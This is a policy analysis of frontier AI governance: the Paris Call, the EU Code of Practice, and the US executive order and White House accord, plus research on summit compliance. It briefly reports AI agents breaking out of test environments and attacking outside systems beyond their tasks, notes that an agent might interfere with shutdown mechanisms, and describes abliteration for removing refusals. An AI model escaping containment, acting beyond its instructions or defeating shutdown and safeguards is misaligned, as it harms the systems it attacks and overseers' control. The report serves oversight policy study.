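The signatories were fairly clear about which risks the framework should cover, naming misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. Developers and public institutes already test for most of these, so the drafters can start from existing work. But the signatories left open which models the framework covers, when testers get access and which results trigger which actions. The wording also weakens after the opening promise. Common standards and tools "would" support the framework, and the repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

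A standard format for results is probably the most useful idea in this part of the text, but it will make results comparable only if it records how testers obtained them. A form that recorded only the score would have shown the nine-point gap between the British and American teams on the Network's reading test, but not the difference in prompting that mostly caused it. If the form also recorded the prompt, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, readers could see such causes.

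The promise to publish covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and the signatories did not settle who decides what is sensitive. Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices with one step in growing a dangerous virus. One finds almost no effect and publishes the result, while the other finds a large effect, classes it as sensitive and publishes nothing. Both have kept their promise, but readers of the repository see only the reassuring result. There are good reasons to withhold such details, but signatories could still list every test they ran so that readers would know which results were missing.

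Developers could train on any test tasks in a public repository, so it would be safer to publish the formats, methods and results and leave the live tasks with the evaluators.

The Network is the obvious body to design the format, but the signatories gave it no task. They only "recognize the role" that it "can play" in making methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They may have been cautious because most of the Network's members did not sign the Call. Of the ten that UK AISI lists, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK did. The other six, including the United States and the EU, have not agreed to build the framework and could reasonably object if the Network began working on it.

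### National authorities and outside evaluators

The second commitment concerns responsibility. Its first and strictest sentence commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

How much this requires depends on the country. Where the authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard for frontier models, a developer can comply by doing nothing. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, whose government did not sign. The governments of other countries where these companies sell their models could act as the competent authority instead, if they have the legal powers.

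Britain's AI Security Institute is among the world's most experienced public testers, but it cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access took 17 days to resume.

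Nine days after the Paris meeting, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law. The missing provisions include statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop a dangerous system, liability rules and whistleblower protection. Almost all ten gaps correspond to something in the Call. Britain therefore signed a text that relies on national authorities while its own authority had few of the necessary powers. Parliament could grant those powers, but the government would first have to propose a law or accept one proposed by someone else.

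Developers made a separate promise on outside evaluation, which is much weaker than the opening sentence. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices probably matters most, because it lets developers continue what they already do, whether that is giving outsiders desks and internal tools or giving them nothing. The clause would probably not have prevented the 17-day gap in September, since a developer could have argued that sharing a model against its own government's wishes was not appropriate.

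Macron overstated the result in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, writing that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone to better evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, independently and publicly. The American government took part but didn't sign, and the text limits independent evaluation to appropriate cases and publication to non-sensitive findings.

### Shutdown mechanisms

The shutdown commitment goes further than most earlier texts. Developers promise, without the qualifier "as appropriate", to implement fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The incidents of summer 2026 show why that last phrase is needed. No customer was involved when OpenAI's unreleased models breached systems at Hugging Face, so switching off the public service would not have stopped them. OpenAI needed a way to stop the agents that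 its own researchers were running.

The clause doesn't specify how fast the mechanism must work, who may use it, or whether anyone has to test it. The last omission is serious because an agent with access to the company's systems might be able to interfere with the mechanism. Microsoft's December 2026 policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, describes a stricter version for high-consequence systems, with a tested "safety brake" under outside control that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity.

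The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control. This limit is unavoidable for open-weight models, which several signatories release, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example through abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. The developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models for research. They did not promise to test before release whether a model's safeguards would survive such editing, although that would have complemented the shutdown clause.

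Two other clauses are weaker than they first appear. Developers are "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, so a company still working on one in 2030 has arguably met this commitment. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but the clause does not commit them to drafting such laws.

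### Incident reports and early warning

In the third commitment, governments, researchers and developers pledge to share information, report incidents and set up early warnings, and they call rapid alert systems essential. The details are much more tentative. Signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents, in sharing timely information about serious ones, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they have not agreed that they need a joint system for sending alerts.

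The Paris Call refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and to earlier signals of serious harm, but defines none of these terms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a usable definition: a control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it.

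This definition would separate the Call's two kinds of incident fairly clearly. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real targets during the British institute's July test would count as a control incident, because nobody had told it to go beyond the task. If a criminal had used the same model to attack the same targets, the attacks would count as a cyber incident, because a person gave the instruction. Both kinds call for warning the victim, but a control incident also calls for investigating the model.

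Three of the ten practices in the American document concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are voluntary, but a developer that followed them would do more than the Call requires, even though the American government did not join it.

To connect such national arrangements, Microsoft suggests that countries agree on compatible categories and common fields for incident reports, designate national points of contact, set up secure channels for notification, and hold cross-border exercises. The points of contact would be the easiest and quickest to arrange, since nine governments could exchange names in a week. An official in Oslo who learns at midnight that an agent is attacking Norwegian hospitals from a data centre in Canada needs to know whom to call.

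The company also separates mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signals. This seems wise, because an early-warning system most needs reports of near misses, and a developer would have a reason to withhold them if it faced the same consequences for reporting a near miss as for a successful attack.

Whistleblowers could provide another warning. Governments "commit" to offer them secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the firmest promise the governments made on their own behalf. Each could keep it without waiting for the others, although protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may require new legislation.

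### The missing risk limits

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, objected that the Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared risk limits. In May 2024, governments had set out to develop proposals for common thresholds before the first Paris summit. Thirty months later, they promised a common framework in a text that does not mention thresholds.

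Because of this omission, developers could respond differently to the same result even once the framework exists. Two developers could report in the standard format that their models took over the same test network in 6 of 10 runs. One could then delay its release for three months to strengthen the safeguards, while the other released its model the next day. The shared evaluation would have worked, since everyone could see that the models were equally capable, but neither developer would have broken a promise.

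The signatories' choice to put methods before limits is defensible, because a limit on a score is meaningless until laboratories measure the score in the same way. A text with hard limits might also have attracted fewer companies. But some limits need little precision. Signatories could have agreed, for example, that no developer would release a model that had escaped from its own test environment until an outsider had reviewed the incident. The lack of a drafting body is at least as serious as the lack of limits, because putting methods first only works if somebody is developing them.

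No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA directly. In his summary, Macron stressed the commitments secured at the meeting, not what they left out. A month later, however, Microsoft published a paper that went well beyond the text it had signed. Microsoft argued that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release, and that governments should set graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. It also called for legislation giving governments advance authority to restrict other capabilities that prove too dangerous.

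### What could fill the framework

Britain is already preparing some of the content. On 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute followed on 12 October with a programme to identify the technical practices that developers most urgently need. The Institute argued that AI progress had outpaced several existing practices and that some risks now emerge during development, before a model reaches the public. The programme therefore fits the Call's clauses on training and internal use better than most existing tests do, since evaluators run those tests shortly before release.

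The institute could also supply its open-source testing software, Inspect. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If signatories ran their tests on the same software, they would avoid some of the accidental differences in marking that spoiled the Network's first results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help set requirements for companies that test AI, particularly for critical infrastructure, and they want Britain's accreditation service to certify the companies that meet them. Their aim is partly to build up a British industry, but certification would also give a meaning to "qualified independent evaluators", which the Call does not define.

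Microsoft offers the most detailed plan for connecting tests across countries. Governments would agree on compatible specifications for evaluations, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and would run joint exercises. They could then recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

For a test of hacking ability, the specification might fix the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. The standard of evidence might require complete logs, and the qualifications might exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer. A Finnish authority could then accept a Japanese result without repeating the test. Somebody would still have to judge whether two methods are equivalent, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in that judgment because it sells in many countries.

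By early December, about four weeks after the signing, there was no public sign of a drafting group, a standard format or a repository. Four weeks is too short a time to conclude that the signatories have dropped the plan, but the text mentions no further meeting, so they have no set occasion when they would have to report progress.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to bring international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Call because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a common framework, and neither was willing to sign the much looser promises made in Paris.

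## The EU code of practice and the White House accord, which set dates and duties

The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework without choosing anyone to write it or a date to finish it. The European Union and the White House have each set some duties and deadlines for their own purposes. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models a way to comply with a law, with some deadlines counted in days. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements: an executive order in June 2026, a testing framework that August, and an accord with six companies in September. Neither approach came out of a worldwide dialogue, but outsiders can find out who is supposed to do what under each, and usually by when.

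### Which models the EU code covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. This category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add models below that threshold.

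Developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed the limit. A common method approximates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in the Network's first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. So the rule covers models that are now far behind the frontier, and it could miss a smaller model that became dangerous with less training compute.

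Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, set out the duties for these models in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in some other way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

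Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They define their own measurable risk levels and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Two companies can therefore still set different limits for biological weapons risk, so the Code leaves the problem from Seoul unsolved. It is much more specific about how a company must reach its decision and whom it must tell.

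### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and not a product of faulty method. The misnamed file in the Network's July 2025 exercise was a failure of internal validity. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. The lack of human defenders weakened Zero Energy's external validity. A result is reproducible if other people get a consistent result from the same data, code and conditions. The maths scores in the Network's pilot were not reproducible at first.

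The appendix contains no pass mark or minimum number of test items. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, compiled practices from machine learning, psychology, economics and biology that "may promote" the three qualities. The tentative wording was appropriate because evaluators had no settled method. Without one, officials in the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, have to judge case by case whether a test was rigorous enough.

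The rules on elicitation are firmer. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A company worried about skilled hackers can't test its model with one plain prompt and report that the model failed. It would have to try better tools, more computing time, different prompts and perhaps further training. For a misuse risk, the American team's approach in the Network's pilot, which put more work into the prompt, would therefore fit the Code better.

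Because what counts as "state of the art" changes as the field advances, the Commission doesn't have to amend the Code whenever evaluators find a better method. But a developer and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art was on the day of the test.

Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators should have access to, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This goes well beyond the Seoul commitments.

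A developer can go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The first exemption may become common if testers are as overstretched as some of them told Axios. The second depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That test is reasonable while benchmarks can still distinguish between models, but it works badly once models reach the top of the scale, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy.

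### Reports, incidents and monitoring after release

Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, each signatory gives the AI Office two main documents. The safety framework covers the company's general approach, and the Model Report covers a particular model, including its test results and the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. A company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

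Companies also have to run lighter tests at set points during a model's life. METR (2025) turned this duty into a template that developers could adapt. It includes trigger points for light and full evaluations, during development and after deployment. For example, a developer might run a short set of hacking tasks each time it doubles the training computation, and a full evaluation if the score rises sharply. This would catch some dangers before staff start using the model internally.

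The deadlines for incidents depend on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

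The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the damage. If an agent damages a power grid on 1 March and its developer traces the attack to its own model on 20 March, the first report is due on 22 March, three weeks after the attack. A developer that never investigated would not have to report the attack at all. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release, through methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding faults. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the released model and must not sue researchers who test it in good faith.

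### From duties to enforcement

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the Code appeared. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began. The Future of Life Institute describes the year in between as a grace period for developers to work with the AI Office. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

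More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the AI Office has to assess its compliance without using the Code as a common standard.

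Mistral signed the code, although METR still listed it in December 2025 as having published no safety framework. Signatories send their full documents to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have met its duty under the code with a framework that the public has never seen.

The first reported inquiries under the new regime concern Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two, possibly that month. The Commission could impose fines only after such an investigation.

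The incidents are awkward first cases because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers them. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over released models but weak ones over the internal testing that caused much of the trouble in 2026. By contrast, the Code's signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

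### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The same three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and then give the government access to it.

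The period of access is "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government jointly select these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, though news accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before ordinary customers.

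The framework sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered two would still comply. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days would still be long by current standards, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days.

The order covers a narrower set of risks than the EU code does. It covers a model only for its hacking ability, so a model that was useless at hacking but very good at helping novices make a virus could escape the process entirely. The order is also narrower than the testing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to a month earlier with CAISI, the government's testing centre. That testing covered misuse and broader national security concerns as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models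 with US government* (2026).

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

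### A framework finished in private

The agencies' work was due on 1 August 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a date when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the withheld framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

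Officials briefed more than ten companies on 4 August. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Both reports can be true if the text changed after the draft. Semafor also noted that companies not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not been able to read.

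The fullest account of the meeting is a Chinese article, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in which 高 (2026) wrote that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. This casts some doubt on how finished the framework was. Officials told the companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. The EU avoids this large gap because its duties for models with systemic risk apply to open ones too.

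At that stage, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the work together. No single department or official was in charge, according to 高. Five Democratic senators had already written to the White House asking what standards it used to assess models.

On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. They wrote in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public" and that the government should develop it transparently. The White House had not released it by the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

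The usual reasons for keeping test tasks private hold for the NSA's hacking tasks and perhaps for its thresholds, but not for the rules on how a company applies, how long a review lasts or who handles a dispute, which the public also can't read. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check whether the agencies met the August deadline and have only the White House's statement that they did.

### The accord and its five steps

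The accord of 29 September is public and two pages long. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU code. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the code, did not sign the accord.

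*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They would monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator would then check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixed the problems.

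This design is sensible and resembles the way banks check their own risk-taking. It is broader than the June order because it covers more than hacking and applies during training. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set common standards, which three of them also want their planned standards authority to do. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the accord's simple terms.

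The accord also had no dates. Those came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what each company agreed to do:

| Date | Step | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named head or an announcement |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
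| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if companies publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Confirmation that it met |

All five dates were still ahead in early December, so nobody yet knows whether the companies will meet them. Most of the steps are easy. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, with no deadline for finishing the audit and no requirements for what the auditor must publish. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

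The order of the steps is also odd. Auditors are due a month before the internal standards, so they may have nothing to audit against at first. They could help to write the standards, but then they would be checking their own work. The board committees are due to meet by the day the standards take effect, and will probably have to review compliance before an auditor has reported.

It has become clearer since August who is responsible on the government's side. Trump announced on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael are vice chairs.

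The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the accord. Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is responsible for a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

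### One incident under both systems

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model that breaks out of its test environment and takes control of a server at a hospital in Lyon. The developer finds out on Monday 1 February 2027. If the EU code applies, the developer owes the AI Office a first report by Saturday, or by Wednesday if the hospital suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The developer's lawyers might reply that the Act's research exemption applies because the model was still in testing.

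The accord has no such exemption. Its signatories promised to prevent this kind of unintended access during both training and deployment. The task force's leaders have also warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they have not said publicly how many days would count as late. The developer would report to Washington, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the hospital or the French government.

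The ideal rule for this incident would combine the Code's more precise deadlines with the accord's wider coverage of what happens inside the laboratory, and would add a duty to warn the country where the damage occurred.

### Enforcement, publicity and use to other countries

The EU has much stronger formal enforcement powers, since its law allows fines and the accord provides for no penalty. But the American government had been tougher in practice by the end of 2026. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. 高 reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to partners that officials approved individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

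A company may therefore keep its voluntary promises because it fears what the government could do otherwise. That fear can work faster than a European investigation. But it is a poor basis for a shared framework, because nobody outside the administration knows which result will lead to which action. Under the EU's system, a company can read the rules in advance, answer the Commission's case and challenge a fine in court. The Commission has yet to show that it will use its powers, however, and by early December it was reportedly still planning its first two investigations.

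Neither side is very open about results. The EU publishes its rules but receives most of the Model Reports in confidence. The White House published the June order and the accord, but not the framework that connects tests to decisions. A foreign official who wanted to know how dangerous a particular model is would learn little from either side, and more from what the developer, METR or the British institute has published.

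Any government can copy the EU's text. Developers that sell in Europe already have to produce the documents it describes, so a request from Kenya or Brazil for the same Model Report would take them little extra work. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter might indicate the practices that will shape global expectations, and METR's model framework is a small sign of this. But other countries would lack the AI Office's power to enforce such requests, especially if their markets are small enough for a developer to leave.

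They could also borrow the accord's four layers, which require no classified information and few technical staff. The NSA's tests are no direct use to them because they cannot see the tasks, thresholds or scores. American reviews can even hinder foreign ones, as Britain's institute found in September 2026. The same secrecy could affect the EU. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions. If an American developer's most worrying test result came from the NSA's classified process, that exception would probably keep it out of the report European officials read.

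## How deadlines and named responsibilities affect adoption

The EU code and the White House accord set deadlines and name who is responsible, unlike most other texts on frontier testing. International relations scholars have long asked whether such details make anyone more likely to act, and most of the evidence comes from promises about subjects other than AI.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

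*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by three properties. Obligation is how strongly the parties are bound, with legally binding commitments at the strong end. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties give others to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes.

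An agreement can be strong on one of three properties and weak on another: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much authority it delegates. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly denied that it was legally binding. Abbott and colleagues rated the G7 low on all three.

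Setting a deadline and naming the person or office that must act both make a commitment more precise. Appointing an outside checker adds delegation. The Seoul companies' promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit was precise because it set a deadline, but it had no legal force and no appointed checker. The Paris Call's promise of a common framework is low on precision, legal force and delegation.

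Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A domestic court can decide what "reckless driving" means, but most international agreements have no such court, so the parties interpret their own promises. Similarly, a developer that promises to support evaluators "where appropriate" decides what is appropriate. A deadline leaves the developer less to interpret because it fixes when the support is due.

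However, a precise rule isn't always more demanding. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. A "drive slowly" sign would reduce their speed to 40, while a 55-mile-per-hour limit would not slow them at all. Similarly, a company that has to publish "a framework" by February can meet the deadline with one that has little substance.

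Promises with deadlines may be kept more often for two reasons. Deadlines may help officials secure staff and money, and they let everyone see when a promise is overdue. Negotiators may also set deadlines mainly for promises they already expect to keep. Suppose they make ten easy promises, each with a 90% chance of being kept, and ten hard ones, each with a 30% chance. If they set deadlines for eight easy promises and two hard ones, on average 78% of the promises with deadlines will be kept, compared with 42% of the others, even if deadlines have no effect. If they set deadlines mostly for hard promises instead, deadlines will appear harmful.

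### Scoring the promises of summits

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked whether members keep their summit promises since 1996. Its analysts choose the most important commitments from each summit's documents and score each member on them about a year later. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100%, the G7's average across all subjects is 78%, according to *G7 France*.

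The analysts also record features of the text that might affect compliance. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) lists more than 20, including timetables of up to a year, longer timetables, specified agents who carry out the work, and the main international organisation for the subject. The group and its collaborators have tested these features several times, with mixed results:

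| Promises tested | Effect of a date | Effect of a named body |
|---|---|---|
| 46 G8 promises on finance and development, 1996–2005 | Higher compliance | No improvement |
| 30 G8 promises on health, 1996–2005 | Higher with a deadline within a year | Higher for the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| 39 G8 promises on climate, 1987–2006 | No effect reported | UN climate body: higher for Canada, lower for the United States |
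| 277 G20 promises on all subjects, 2008–2018 | Lower compliance | Not tested |

The health study is the most favourable to deadlines and named bodies. In *Making G8 leaders deliver*, Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007) found that a timetable of a year or less was associated with a score 0.65 points higher on the scale from −1 to +1, and giving some of the work to the WHO with a score 0.55 points higher. If timetables made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The corresponding probability for the WHO result is about 6%.

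These are large effects, but only four of the 30 promises had a one-year timetable, and only two named the WHO, scoring +1.00 and +0.11. In the study's scores, the four promises with short deadlines average +0.77 and the other 26 average +0.41, a gap of 0.36. The rest of the deadline effect comes from adjusting for other features, which is fragile with so few cases. Naming an agent of any sort made no visible difference. Promises that named one average about +0.42, and the rest about +0.48.

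None of the 30 promises required leaders to review their progress at a later summit, so the study can't show whether such a review would have helped. Still, a scheduled review is one of the simplest things the Paris Call lacks.

*Explaining Compliance with Regional and Global Summit Commitments* (Kirton and Bracht, 2015) reports that a later study of 35 health promises confirmed the benefit of a short deadline but found that timetables longer than a year lowered compliance. It also examines Caribbean leaders' 2007 promises on chronic diseases. Seven years later, countries had carried out the resulting measures at an average rate of only 43%. Six of the eight commitments behind the more widely adopted measures included text that guided implementation, such as the name of a responsible institution, compared with three of the eight behind the other measures.

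In the G20, by contrast, deadlines are associated with lower compliance. Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, used 5,407 assessments of individual members and found that compliance was about 15% lower when a promise contained a specific date and about 12% higher when it used strongly binding verbs. With data up to 2021, Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, reported that members were 40% less likely to comply with promises that had a date and 37% less likely to comply with those that had a timetable of several years.

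Those last two figures are almost certainly changes in odds, since the same charts include increases of more than 100%. G20 members fully meet 54% of their promises. Cutting the odds by 40% would lower that rate to about 41%, a fall of 13 percentage points. This is close to the earlier estimate, but the two studies share much of their data, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

Kirton and Rapson suggest that a date makes a promise harder to keep. The scoring method may also lower compliance scores for promises with dates, even if governments do no less. Suppose leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, members must raise their shares of $20 billion in the first year to comply fully. If the leaders had promised only to "increase" funding, a much smaller sum might have been enough.

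The G20 result counts against the idea that negotiators put dates mainly on easy promises, because dated promises should then have scored better. But neither G20 study explained more than about 8% of the variation in compliance. The analysts also leave out promises that are too vague to measure, so the data can't be used to measure how much better a precise promise does than a very vague one.

The evidence on named bodies is just as mixed. Rapson and Kirton found that setting up an official G7 body on the same subject as a promise raised the odds of compliance by 22%, which would lift a 62% compliance rate to about 67%. *G7 France* (Kokotsis, 2026) reports 78% compliance with energy promises that mentioned outside agencies or institutions, and 86% with ambitious promises in strongly binding language.

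A monitoring body may not improve compliance if it belongs to the governments it monitors. After the G8 created its own Accountability Working Group in 2009, average compliance with health promises fell from 78% to 65%. Kirton and Bracht suspected the group of "peer protection rather than peer pressure". Another possible explanation is that many governments were cutting their budgets in those years because of the financial crisis.

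The contrast between short and long timetables is probably the most useful finding for a text like the Paris Call. Leaders can be held to a one-year deadline while they are still in office, but a distant deadline may fall to their successors. Even this finding rests on a small number of health promises by governments, and companies may behave differently.

### The White House pledges of 2023

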